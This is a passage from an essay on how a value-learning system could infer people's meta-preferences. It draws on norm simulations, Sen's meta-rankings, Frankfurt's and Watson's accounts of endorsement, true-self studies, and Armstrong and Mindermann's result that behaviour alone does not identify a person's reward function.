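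Galan and Izquierdo also cut to a tenth both what an agent loses by punishing a non-punisher and what the non-punisher loses. They consider this more realistic, since people grumble at a latecomer but seldom at colleagues who fail to grumble. With these values, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 12%, and in their simulations the norm quickly collapsed. By contrast, when they increased the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs. Agents that were more willing to take risks were easier to catch, so failing to punish them remained dangerous.

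A later replication, however, broadly supported Axelrod. It also found that norms emerged more efficiently when agents could punish defectors and non-punishers at different rates, whereas Galan and Izquierdo had expected a norm to need a close link between the two rates. In *The Evolution of Norms*, Bendor and Swistak argue deductively that norms of punishing people for what they did to someone else are necessary to stabilise behaviour in a large class of evolutionary games.

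These models support the first part of Bostrom's account only under some assumptions, and they don't cover the part about motives. Axelrod's agents have no attitude to their own vengefulness, and his metanorm is a rule about acts, not a preference about preferences. The agents punish only because they might otherwise be punished, which is why the norm is so fragile. People who had come to hate cheating for its own sake would keep punishing it when nobody was checking. Axelrod listed such internalisation among the mechanisms that might sustain a norm, but his simulation of metanorms does not include it.

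### The gap between "should" and "would"

Psychologists have studied the later part of the sequence more directly, by asking people what they think of their own reactions. In research from around 1990, Patricia Devine, Margo Monteith and their colleagues asked participants to imagine encounters with members of a group that often faces prejudice, such as a Black passenger sitting down next to them on a bus. Participants rated how they should react by their own standards and how they actually would. They also reported how they felt about the match between the two.

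Many people expected to react with more unease than they thought they should. Among those who scored low on a measure of prejudice, people with a wider gap between the two reactions tended to feel more guilt and self-criticism. Martin resembles the low scorers with a wide gap. Some high scorers also had a wide gap, but they tended to feel a general discomfort and little guilt.

Bicchieri argues that people feel guilty about violating an expectation only if they accept it as legitimate, which may explain the difference between the two groups. Someone who lives among liars who still expect him to tell the truth may worry about being caught lying, but he has no reason to feel guilty. The participants who felt guilty had apparently accepted the standard as their own, while the others may only have known what people expected of them.

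Still, these studies do not show that norms create meta-preferences. An answer about how one should react may be only an opinion, as Tomas's view of envy can be. Guilt makes a wish to change more likely, but some people feel guilty about something for years and would not change it even if they easily could. The link between the gap and guilt also does not show where the standard came from. A participant might have absorbed it from disapproving parents, as Bostrom's account would suggest, or reached it by thinking about what it is like to be the other passenger.

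### Sen's ranking of preference orderings

Norms often require people to act against their own interest, so it is not obvious why anyone would want the preferences that go with them. Amartya Sen approached this through the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In Bicchieri's version, the payoffs are in money, and each person gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two people who care only about their own money will both defect and get 1 each.

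Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, compared this ordering of the four outcomes with two others that the same people might have. The prisoner's dilemma scores in the table are the sums of money. The other scores are invented, and only their order matters.

| This person | The other person | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 4 | 4 |
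| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Someone with assurance preferences wants to do what the other person does. He would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit him, but he would also rather defect than be exploited. Two such people will cooperate if they trust each other. If they don't, both will defect. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because neither could do better by changing his choice alone. People with other-regarding preferences cooperate whatever they expect the other person to do.

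Suppose the two people keep their original preferences but act as if they had other-regarding ones. Both cooperate, and each gets 3 instead of 1, so they do better by their real preferences than if both had acted on them. Sen proposed that morality involves a ranking of whole preference orderings, which he called a meta-ranking. In this example, other-regarding preferences rank above assurance preferences, which rank above prisoner's dilemma preferences. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen argued that a single preference ranking for each person is too simple to represent commitment, which can lead people to act against their own preferences.

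The payoffs alone do not give either person a reason to want to be more moral. If one person acts on other-regarding preferences, the other gets 4 by keeping his own preferences and 3 by changing them to match. If one person defects, the other gets 1 by keeping his own preferences and 0 by changing them. Choosing which preferences to act on is therefore another prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. Each person has a selfish reason to want both of them to change, but none to want to change alone. Critics objected along these lines that Sen had not resolved the conflict between what is best for each and what is best for both.

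The calculation is different if people can see one another's preferences. A person with assurance preferences can then get 3 by cooperating with others who have them, and 1 by defecting against anyone who would exploit him. A person with prisoner's dilemma preferences gets 1 from anyone who sees through him, unless he finds a partner with other-regarding preferences to exploit. So among people who are hard to fool, a selfish man has some reason to wish he had assurance preferences. He has less reason to wish for other-regarding preferences, since with those he would get 0 from every defector he met. Self-interest and Sen's moral ranking both favour a change, but self-interest favours assurance preferences, while Sen's ranking puts other-regarding preferences first.

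Social norms in Bicchieri's sense produce something close to assurance preferences. Her norm-follower ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, and cooperating alone last. She describes the norm as transforming the original game into one in which people mainly want to coordinate. Observed cooperation is therefore ambiguous to a learner. A woman who cooperates with a stranger may care about him, may trust him to follow the norm, or may be acting from commitment against her own preferences. If a system inferred from her choice that she valued the stranger's income for its own sake, it might start giving him her money.

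### Endorsed norms and feared sanctions

Bicchieri distinguishes three reasons for obeying a norm: fear of punishment, a desire to please, and a belief that others' expectations are reasonable. All three can produce the same behaviour while somebody is watching. One way to tell them apart is to see what a person does when nobody can punish or thank him. Bicchieri expects fear and the desire to please to lose their force when people act anonymously and have no noticeable effect on anyone, whereas people who find the norm reasonable still have a reason to follow it. If Tomas lands a large catch on an empty beach at night and leaves some of it at a neighbour's door, he is probably not doing it to avoid gossip.

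The test can go wrong because removing a sanction for everyone also changes what people expect of one another. Suppose Tomas has assurance preferences with the scores in the table, and let p be the probability that another fisherman shares. Sharing is worth 4p to him and keeping the fish is worth 3p + (1 − p), so he shares only if p is above one half. If fines had kept 80% of the village sharing, and he expects 40% to share once the fines end, he will stop, though he may care about the norm as much as before. A fair test would have to remove the sanction for him alone and leave him confident that the others will still share.

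People can also keep following a norm they do not endorse. Bicchieri stresses that people often follow norms automatically, in response to cues in the situation, without weighing the consequences. In Bostrom's account, the internal warning continues after the punishments that trained it have stopped. The man who grew up among people hostile to outsiders would probably feel ashamed of his friendliness even in a city where nobody minded it. His shame shows that he has internalised the norm, but whether he endorses it depends on what he thinks of the shame, and he might be glad to be rid of it.

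Even when fear plays no part, a learner may not know whether someone is following a norm or simply cares about the other person. Bicchieri suggests an experiment to distinguish the two. A player in the prisoner's dilemma learns that the other player will have to do the opposite of whatever she does. If she cooperates, she gets 0 and the other player gets 4; if she defects, the payoffs are reversed. A benevolent person should accept the loss if it is not too large. Someone who cooperates only because it is the norm has no reason to cooperate here, since the other player will defect if she does.

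A system could instead ask people what they would do if nobody could punish them. Bicchieri imagines asking a truthful man whether he would still tell the truth in a world of systematic liars, and remarks that he has probably never thought about it, so his answer may be as underdefined as the dieter's view of liposuction. Norms about motives raise a difficulty of their own. Where people despise those who behave well only from fear, someone who does so has good reason to claim that he acts from conviction, and he may believe it himself. Telling him that nobody will punish the act doesn't protect him from what people would think of an honest answer.

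Someone can also endorse a norm but follow it only under threat of punishment. The dieter keeps bacon out of reach because he knows he will eat it otherwise, and a person may value a sanction for the same reason. If Tomas stops sharing when the fines end, it would help to know whether he would bring them back for himself alone, since wanting them back for everybody might show only that he wants his neighbours to share. Martin does something similar when he asks a colleague to run the first round of applications by email, giving up some control to keep his aversion from affecting the result. But he might make the same request because he feared a complaint, so it would help to know whether he had any reason to expect one.

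## Whether the higher-order preference should prevail

Martin, the recruiter, wishes he had no aversion to foreign accents. Most people would think a system that helps him hire staff should act on this wish and ignore the aversion, perhaps simply because they disapprove of the aversion too. But another argument for siding with the wish relies only on Martin having a view about one of his own preferences, whether or not prejudice is bad. If that argument is sound, a value learner could settle every conflict of this kind with one rule.

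### The argument from endorsement

The argument grew out of Frankfurt's discussion of the unwilling addict, although he was writing about free will, not value learning. It has four steps.

1. People identify with the desires they endorse, meaning the ones they want to be moved by.
2. They regard the desires they reject as alien, more like something that happens to them than something they want.
3. So what a person endorses shows what he values, and the strength of a desire he rejects does not.
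4. A value learner should act on what a person values. It should therefore side with the meta-preference whenever a first-order preference conflicts with it.

Each step looks plausible in the case of the unwilling addict. Greenspan, a philosopher who has written on Frankfurt, says such an addict views her addicted desires as external to herself. If she asked a system to keep her away from her dealer and it refused because she had bought the drug every day for a year, it would have badly misunderstood her.

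David Lewis defended a stronger version of the third step in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Michael Smith and Mark Johnston. The third step treats endorsement as a sign of what someone values, whereas Lewis held that valuing something is the same as desiring to desire it. An addict can desire his high without valuing it, so valuing cannot be the same as desiring. Lewis also rejected the view that valuing something is believing or judging it to be valuable. On his account, an addict who wants to want sobriety values it, even when it doesn't attract him at all.

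Lewis distinguished what people value from what is a value. In the reprint of his contribution (Lewis 1999), he said roughly that something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. The condition lets him say that people can value the wrong things. His theory would suit a value learner because it reduces facts about value to facts about psychology. A system that could detect desires, and desires about desires, could find out what somebody values now without settling any ethical question.

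Frankfurt's doctor is an awkward case for this definition. He wants to crave a drug that he does not want to take, and nobody would say that he values the drug. Restricting the definition to desires that a person wants for their own sake would exclude him, since he wants the craving only as a means to understanding his patients. But it would not exclude a man who found craving interesting in itself, and who valued the experience of desiring the drug but not the drug. A learner that followed Lewis's definition would therefore have to determine whether someone wants a desire because of its object or because of what it is like to have it.

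### Why stop at the second order?

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a person should care about a desire merely because it is about another desire. He pointed out that someone could also be a wanton, in Frankfurt's sense, about his second-order desires, and not care which prevails. They are still desires, so bringing them into a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Martin might want to be free of prejudice and also want to trust his instincts about people. Both wishes are second-order, so one cannot tell from their order which is more truly his. He might have a third-order desire that favours one of them, but one could then ask why he should care about that desire, and so on without end.

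Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a version of the problem in which someone uses a microchip to implant a second-order desire in a victim. The victim now endorses one of his first-order desires, but the endorsement seems no more his own than the craving was the addict's. One could also require a third-order desire in favour of the second-order one, but whoever implanted the second could have implanted the third as well.

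Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He answered that when someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Watson found this arbitrary, because someone who calls a commitment decisive in this sense is only saying that they will not go up another level, and has not explained why the desire they stopped at is their own.

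Frankfurt gave a better answer in a later paper, "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), where he compared the person to someone checking a sum. She could keep checking, but she reasonably stops once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a person can stop questioning a desire when he is wholehearted about it, meaning that he has no reservations and expects to find none. As Greenspan summarizes the resulting view, free will requires clear-cut commitments at the upper level that lead to action.

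The comparison with arithmetic is only partly convincing. A sum has a right answer whatever the person adding it believes, so getting the same result repeatedly is evidence that the result is right. Someone who examines his desires and finds no reservations has learned only that he has none at present. He may have none because he is worn out, or because he grew up among people who never raised the question. Wholeheartedness also doesn't require a higher-order preference. A father may love his daughter without reservation and have no opinion about his love, and if wholeheartedness makes a desire someone's own, his love is already his own.

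A value learner needs a rule mainly for people who are divided, and Frankfurt's answer helps least with them. If Martin wants both to be free of prejudice and to trust his instincts, he may not be wholehearted about either wish, and the learner would still have no rule for deciding which should prevail.

### What a person judges worth doing

Watson's own proposal distinguished valuing from desiring without using orders of desire. He argued that people deciding what to do first ask which course of action is most worth pursuing. They do not usually ask which of their desires they want to prevail. Suppose an engineer concludes that she should take a job abroad. Her reasons for taking it are also reasons for wanting her desire for the job to prevail over her dread of moving. She therefore acquires a meta-preference, but all its authority comes from her judgement about the job.

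If Watson is right, endorsement is still good evidence of what people value, because people usually have the same reasons for both. But the evidence is indirect, and a learner might do better to ask the engineer what she thinks of the job. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that the person would say, when calm and not deceiving himself, define a good and defensible life. He admits that most people have not really worked out such a conception. He also warns that some desires influence a person's judgement while they last. A man may think another drink worthwhile only while he wants one, so a system that asked him then would record an endorsement he would later reject.

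Watson agrees that people sometimes want things they place no value on. He describes a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value at all on the blow, rather than a small value that other considerations outweigh, so a learner that credited him with a slight preference for injuring people would be mistaken.

A person can reject a desire without disowning it in this way. Watson contrasts two men who both want not to act on their sexual inclinations. One considers the inclinations the work of the devil and thinks he loses nothing by resisting them. The other sees something good in sex but has decided that a celibate life will be more fulfilling, so he loses something by abstaining. A learner that deleted every unendorsed desire would represent the first man's opinion correctly, but it would miss the second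 man's loss and give him bad advice if he ever reconsidered.

People can also be alienated from their scruples. In another of Watson's examples, a woman raised to believe that divorce is always wrong remains averse to it even after she stops seeing any reason to stay in her marriage. She may still call divorce wicked and feel guilty at the thought of it. A learner could easily mistake her guilt for a considered judgement against her wish to leave, when her judgement in fact supports leaving. In his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Smith draws a related distinction between recognising a norm and embracing it. Someone can know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person, and not care. The woman's case is more difficult than the letter-writer's because the old rule still influences her even though she no longer believes in it.

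### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Someone can believe in a bad rule as well as feel drawn to follow it. Jonathan Bennett discussed a fictional case in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974). In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy from the slave-owning South, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As Jim seems to get closer to freedom, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He has learned that helping a slave escape is stealing, and Jim's owner never did Huck any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white. Afterwards he concludes that he is too weak to do right, and decides to stop trying.

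Huck's sympathy for Jim is a first-order preference. At first his conscience condemns only what he is doing, but later he tries to pray to become a better kind of boy, which is a wish about his own character. The argument from endorsement implies that a learner should treat his sympathy as an alien impulse and help him turn Jim in. Watson's account seems to give the same result, because Huck, unlike the woman who no longer believes in her rule about divorce, has never doubted the rule about slaves and would repeat it in a cool moment.

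Defenders of endorsement might reply that Huck's wish to reform is not wholehearted, since he finds that he cannot pray because he knows he does not mean it. That is a fair reading, but a boy with the same upbringing and a little more conviction would have meant it, and helping him send Jim back would be no better. Lewis could appeal to ideal conditions, under which Huck might see what is wrong with slavery. But then the idealisation would be what protects Jim, and it would make no difference that Huck's wish is a higher-order one.

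A bolder reply is that Huck does value returning slaves to their owners, and behaves better than his values. This preserves the link between endorsement and value, but makes it hard to accept that a learner should always act on what a person values. Adding a rule against harming third parties would protect Jim, but it would still be implausible that Huck's affection for him is something alien, like the squash player's urge.

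In "Praise, Blame and the Whole Self" (1999), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder explained the difference by arguing that an act reflects on a person to the extent that the attitudes behind it are well integrated with the rest of his personality. Huck enjoys Jim's company, remembers his kindness, and apologises to him after a cruel joke. His sympathy is connected with much else that he does and feels, whereas the squash player's urge probably soon disappears. Arpaly and Schroeder were writing about praise and blame, so a value learner would have to adapt their criterion. It also may not always settle which preference should prevail, since Huck's conscience is connected with nearly everything the adults around him taught him.

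Bennett accepted that people should sometimes act against their sympathies. For example, a mother is right to hand her terrified child to a doctor even when she feels an urge to keep hold of him. Huck's story shows only that a person's judgment of a preference can be worse than the preference itself.

### Observers and the "true self"

Readers who side with Huck's sympathy may be relying on their own opinion of slavery, even if they believe they have noticed something about Huck. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied this kind of judgement by asking people which of someone's behaviours reflect his "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of him. In their first experiment, about 130 participants read about people very different from themselves who had changed in some way, for instance as fathers. The changes were morally good, bad or neutral. Participants chose whether a change came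 from the true self or from a more superficial "surface self", and also gave a rating on a scale.

Participants were more likely to see the true self in good changes than in bad ones. Whether the change was good or bad accounted for 39% of the variation in the forced choices and 33% in the ratings, as measured by partial eta squared, which leaves out variation due to other factors in the analysis. The second experiment had about 200 participants, all self-described liberals or conservatives. Each group was more likely to see the true self in changes towards its own side's values, but this effect was much smaller, at 4% (95% confidence interval 0 to 11%).

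Newman and colleagues also described a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Like Martin, he has a desire that conflicts with his moral convictions. Liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to attribute the conviction to it. A rule that favored whatever a person endorses would have agreed with the conservatives here, but they apparently weren't following such a rule. Like the liberals, they chose the side they themselves approved of.

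Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two experiments with 803 Americans recruited online. They again found a difference between good and bad changes, but it was smaller, at 20% for the forced choices and 22% for the ratings. The effect of political views was much larger than before, at 35% (confidence interval 29% to 41%). Part of the increase may be due to Lee and Feldman revising the descriptions and letting participants call themselves independent. The direction of the political effect is therefore better established than its size. They did not repeat the third experiment, which touched on religion, so their findings support the result about the conflicted man only indirectly.

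They also explored whether people see the true self in changes that they think society approves of. The correlations were positive but weak, between 0.10 and 0.30 for the political changes. Even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation. So observers may be influenced a little by the norms around them as well as by their own opinions.

These findings matter for any value learner trained on human labels. Suppose labellers read about the conflicted man and record what they think he really wants, and that liberal labellers choose his attraction 80% of the time and conservative ones 30% (these figures are invented). In a panel that is 70% liberal, 65% of the answers will favour the attraction, since 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65. In a panel that is 70% conservative, only 45% will. A majority vote would therefore attribute opposite values to the same man, depending on the panel. Hiring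 more labellers in the same proportions would make the wrong answer look more certain.

Asking labellers what someone values, without mentioning a true self, would probably not avoid the problem. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2015) cites earlier studies which found that people's beliefs about what a person values, and about whether he has shown weakness of will, also depend on whether they approve of his behaviour. It would be safer to have labellers record what the person said and did, and to have people with opposing views label the same cases so that their disagreements are visible.

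The experiments also cast some doubt on the argument from endorsement. Its second step relies on people's sense that the desires they reject are not really theirs. If people tend to exclude from the true self whatever they think bad, that sense may just be disapproval in another form, rather than separate evidence that the desires are alien. Newman and colleagues asked about other people, so extending their finding to how people see their own desires is conjecture. Still, it would be surprising if people were much more detached about themselves.

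### Precedence or weight

Armstrong has used two different rules for conflicts between preferences of different orders. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he models a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function and a set of biases, and counts something as a bias only if the person endorses treating it as one. Higher-order preferences in this model take precedence over all lower-order ones. But in his 2019 research agenda, he writes that a weakly held meta-preference need not overrule a strongly held first-order preference. His example of a weak meta-preference is a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour. This desire might conflict with strong preferences such as love for a particular person or empathy for an enemy, which is close to what Huck feels for Jim.

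Armstrong had already mentioned in the earlier piece that one might want to weigh preferences against meta-preferences, so this was not entirely a change of mind. He assumed then that meta-preferences took precedence because it was not clear how the weighing would work. He also recommended keeping close to the meta-preferences that people feel most strongly about, so strength already mattered to him. By 2019 he had a procedure for weighing them, but that does not settle whether a learner should use it. There are arguments both for weighing and for giving meta-preferences precedence.

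The case for precedence is that a meta-preference is about the preference it conflicts with. When Martin wishes his aversion had no influence on his choices, he already knows that he has the aversion and roughly how strong it is. A system that lets the aversion keep some influence because it is strong overrules him on the one point he has considered. Precedence also protects people whose unwanted desires are powerful. The unwilling addict acts on her craving every day and on her wish for a cure perhaps twice a year. A learner that judges strength by behaviour will give the craving far more weight, and it will treat any objection she makes as another weak preference that the craving outweighs.

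The case for weighting begins with Watson's regress. If a second-order desire is just one more competing desire, it needs some reason other than its order to prevail, and an obvious candidate is how much it matters to the person. Under strict precedence, even the faintest wish to be more conventional would override an unconventional lifelong love. Armstrong assumes that people have only noisy knowledge of their own meta-preferences, so under strict precedence a system that misread a passing remark as a meta-preference could also override something a person cares about deeply. With weighting, a remark that gave weak evidence of a weak wish would have only a small effect.

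Which preference takes precedence also depends heavily on how one describes the case. The guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake can be described as having a third-order preference or a second-order one, although her choice and her reasons are the same. A rule that the highest-order preference always prevails can therefore give different results for the two descriptions, and nobody has proposed a way to decide which description is correct.

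Partial endorsement of a lower-order preference does not rule out giving the higher-order one precedence. In the 2019 agenda, Armstrong considers fear on amusement park rides, which are extremely safe. People do not want the fear to cripple them, but they do not want the ride to feel bland either. A meta-preference for a moderate amount of fear could take precedence without any weighing if the person had a definite amount in mind. Most people probably don't, and a learner would have to infer the amount from how much they enjoy different rides.

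Any weighting rule has to specify what the weights measure. Watson notes that "what one most wants" can mean either what one desires most strongly or what one values most. If weight means the power to produce action, the addict's craving gets the greater weight. If it means how much she values something, whoever assigns the weights has already decided how far to trust her endorsements. Armstrong partly avoids the first difficulty by looking for preferences in the comparisons people make in thought and weighting those preferences by their intensity. An addict who calmly compares a year with the drug to a year without it may intensely prefer the year without it, however often she gives in.

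On these arguments, weighting is the better default for a learner, provided that the learner does not measure weight by behaviour alone. Someone who thinks higher-order preferences deserve priority can still give them priority, because Armstrong's agenda lets people's views about the procedure change the weights. For Martin, the result would depend on how much his wish to be rid of his aversion matters to him. If he would give up a lot to be rid of it, the aversion should have little or no influence on his shortlists. The learner's only evidence of how much the wish matters may be a remark to a friend and some shame after an interview.

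## Inferring meta-preferences from behaviour and speech

Before a system can weigh Martin's wish against his aversion, it has to infer that he has the wish and how much it matters to him. It can use what he does and says as evidence, but both are ambiguous, and no amount of such evidence would remove all the ambiguity.

### Wants and planning

Behaviour depends on what a person wants and on how well she turns her wants into action, and nobody can observe either directly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write R for a person's reward function and p for her planner. A planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, π, which is a complete description of what she would do in every situation. It includes all her good sense, along with her biases, forgetfulness and bad habits. A planner and a reward function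 fit her behaviour when

p(R) = π.

A smoker has a cigarette when there are some on the table. When there are none in the house, he stays in and goes without, though the shop is open. He may value smoking at 2 and a trip to the shop at −3, and always pick the option with the higher total. Or he may want to quit, and so value smoking at −2, but take any cigarette within reach without thinking and choose sensibly the rest of the time.

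| | Cigarettes on the table | None in the house |
|---|---|---|
| What he does | Smokes | Stays in |
| If he likes smoking and plans well | Smoking scores 2, abstaining 0 | Going out to buy some scores −1, staying in 0 |
| If he wants to quit and plans badly | Smoking scores −2, abstaining 0, but he smokes on impulse | Going out to buy some scores −5, staying in 0 |

Both explanations fit the record exactly, but a system that inferred he liked smoking would help by keeping the packet full, while one that inferred he wanted to quit would help by hiding it.

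More observations would not settle the question. If the smoker throws his cigarettes away every Sunday night, he may want to quit, or he may be content to smoke and like a fresh packet on Mondays. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an alternative explanation is always available, because for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one step, since the planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. The smoker's behaviour is therefore compatible with his wanting only to sail round the world and planning very badly. The proof applies even to a system that already has his whole policy, and so could learn nothing more by watching him.

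Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every score in a reward function doesn't change behaviour, so that ambiguity is harmless. Others disappear once an observer has seen a rational agent in enough different surroundings. This one remains because the agent may be irrational in all of them, and it can do harm. A course of action's regret is how far it falls short of the best one, judged by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever a system does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function, and behaviour alone cannot rule that function out.

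In practice, most systems assume a particular planner, usually a "noisily rational" one that picks better options more often and makes its mistakes at random. Under the formula that reward models use, a smoker who accepts 95 of every 100 cigarettes values smoking about 2.9 points above abstaining. The formula treats the five refusals as accidents and has no way to represent a smoker who accepts the other 95 against his own wishes. Noisy rationality explains human behaviour fairly well on various data sets, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, but the inference goes wrong when people keep making the same mistake.

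### Why the simplest explanation is no better

The sailing theory is far-fetched, and scientists usually avoid such theories by preferring simpler ones that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

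Unfortunately, some absurd pairs are only slightly longer, because a short program can construct them from the smoker's policy. In one, he wants nothing and acts from routine. In another, he gets a point for whatever he does, so he loves both smoking at the table and staying in. In a third, he loses a point for whatever he does and always chooses the worst option.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish an explanation from its mirror image. Suppose the smoker who likes smoking and plans well has the sign of every score reversed and picks the lowest total instead of the highest. Smoking is now worth −2 and a trip to the shop is worth 3. With cigarettes on the table he smokes, because −2 is lower than 0. With none in the house he stays in, because going out to buy some and smoking would total 1. In this version he hates smoking, yet his behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer.

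Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a real person is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to specify the strength of this effect for each person and product. This part of their argument is qualitative, and they offer its conclusion as a conjecture. But the mirror image does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity cannot identify what someone wants.

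People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone.

One could assume that a person's reasoning shows what she wants. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house instead of folding. She may want his money and think his cards are probably weaker. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confident manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two aims are opposites in this hand, though she plans well in either case. An observer who could follow her reasoning would know which aim she had, provided he could distinguish her estimate of the cards from her judgement of Bob.

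### Influences that a person disowns

The smoker's own opinion of his habits could help to decide between these explanations. Armstrong's rule counts an influence as a bias only if the person endorses treating it as one. This excludes most of the absurd explanations, because hardly anyone would agree that they always pick the worst option. And if the smoker says that he often lights up just because the packet is there, and wishes he didn't, that is a reason to doubt that he plans well.

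The learner still can't conclude that the smoker wants to quit. Once it disregards the cigarettes he takes because they are within reach, the only evidence left is that he doesn't go out to buy any. He would stay in whether smoking were worth −2 or 2 to him, since the trip is worth −3 to him. When someone disowns an influence, a learner knows which behaviour to discount, but the remaining behaviour may not be enough to show what that person would want without the influence. The smoker would have to say more, for example that he would refuse a cigarette whenever he stopped to think.

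Anything more he says is also behaviour, and therefore part of the policy that Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers. He may mean it when he says he wants to quit, or he may be content and say what his wife would like to hear. To infer his wishes from his words, the system needs an assumption about when people mean what they say, and it can't learn this by listening to him for longer. Consulting his meta-preferences therefore still requires a normative assumption, but at a higher level.

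Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to help a human achieve her goals, assumes that the human knows her own reward function. *Learning (meta-)preferences* points out that, without a further assumption, such a system could reasonably rely on either her words or her actions when they conflict, because nothing in its design favours one over the other.

Moving the assumption up a level is still worthwhile, because a short rule is much easier to check than a list of every human bias. "Believe what people say about their own habits when they are calm and have nothing to gain" covers smoking, prejudice and procrastination, and anyone can examine it and object. However, Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting a person's assessment of his own rationality. They cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose participants disagreed about which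 choices were rational in a puzzle about gambles known as the Allais paradox. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Americans and Indians also explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If a system adopted the smoker's view of himself, that view would partly reflect his upbringing and the last argument he heard.

### Evidence of a wish to be different

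Regret is one sign that people are unhappy with their own preferences, but it is often about how things turned out. A woman who makes a sensible bet and loses may regret the bet without wishing she were more timid. Regret is better evidence when things went well and the person still wishes she had acted from a different motive.

Shame can come from a norm that a person has absorbed but does not endorse. It also depends on who knows. A man may feel little shame for years about a habit he would like to break, then a great deal when a colleague finds out, although his wish to break it is no stronger.

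When a smoker precommits by paying for a box that locks away his cigarettes until evening, the expense makes this evidence of a wish to smoke less harder to fake. Even so, he may have bought the box to stop guests from taking his cigarettes. Precommitment also can't reveal the wishes of people who don't foresee temptation, whom economists call naive, as opposed to sophisticated people, who anticipate their own lapses. A naive smoker who badly wants to quit will take no precautions because he expects to resist, so a system that looked only for precautions would conclude that he is content to smoke. A precaution also doesn't always reflect a wish the person would stand by. For example, a lawyer may have locked away his savings for his pension even though he wishes he cared less about it.

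Stated wishes are the most direct evidence, and norms distort them the most. In an invented example, 60% of the staff at Martin's firm really wish to be free of prejudice. At a public meeting 95% of them say so, but so do 80% of the others, because the firm expects it. Then 57% of the staff have the wish and profess it, and 32% only profess it. The probability that somebody who professes the wish has it is 57/89, or about 64%. This is only slightly above the original 60%, so the system learns almost nothing from the statement. If an anonymous survey reduced the two rates to 90% and 20%, the probability would rise to about 87%. In general, a professed wish is weak evidence where everybody is expected to profess it. It is much better evidence when it goes against the norm, as when a man whose neighbours are hostile to outsiders says he would like to be friendlier.

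The timing of a statement also matters. *Learning (meta-)preferences* mentions addicts who say they prefer to stay addicted, but who might have said they never wanted to start if they had never done so. Both statements could be sincere.

Combining several kinds of evidence about a meta-preference helps if their errors have different causes. But a smoker who dreads his wife's disapproval may regret every cigarette she notices, feel ashamed, hand her the packet and announce that he is giving up. All of this evidence comes from the same fear, so its agreement does little to show that he wants to stop wanting cigarettes.

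### Questions that change the answer

A person has few of her preferences in mind at any moment, although a question would bring up many of them. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes to define her preferences by how she would react to short interventions, such as a friend's question or an email, that make her judge one state of affairs better than another. She has to think about the intervention but doesn't have to answer. Each intervention has to be the first within a short period, perhaps a week, so that no earlier one has changed her mind. Since only one intervention can come first, the system learning her preferences has to estimate how she would have reacted to the others.

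Armstrong calls such an intervention a one-step hypothetical if it raises an issue she has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a living tribe were discovered. When a reader asked whether questions like this reveal a hidden preference or force people to make one up, Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expects the answers to contradict one another more than answers to familiar questions do, but he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative.

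*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) illustrates this with a person who puts a price on a small violin. Her answers to many imagined questions average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. Her price therefore depends on her meta-preferences about how to weigh those answers. Suppose ten morning answers average 4, six midday answers average 6 and four evening answers average 8.5, which gives an overall average of 5.5. Giving the three times of day equal weight would raise it to about 6.2, and if she thinks she judges best in the evening, the figure should be 8.5. She might also regard her fondness for the word "handmade" as a passing sentiment and want the system to discount it.

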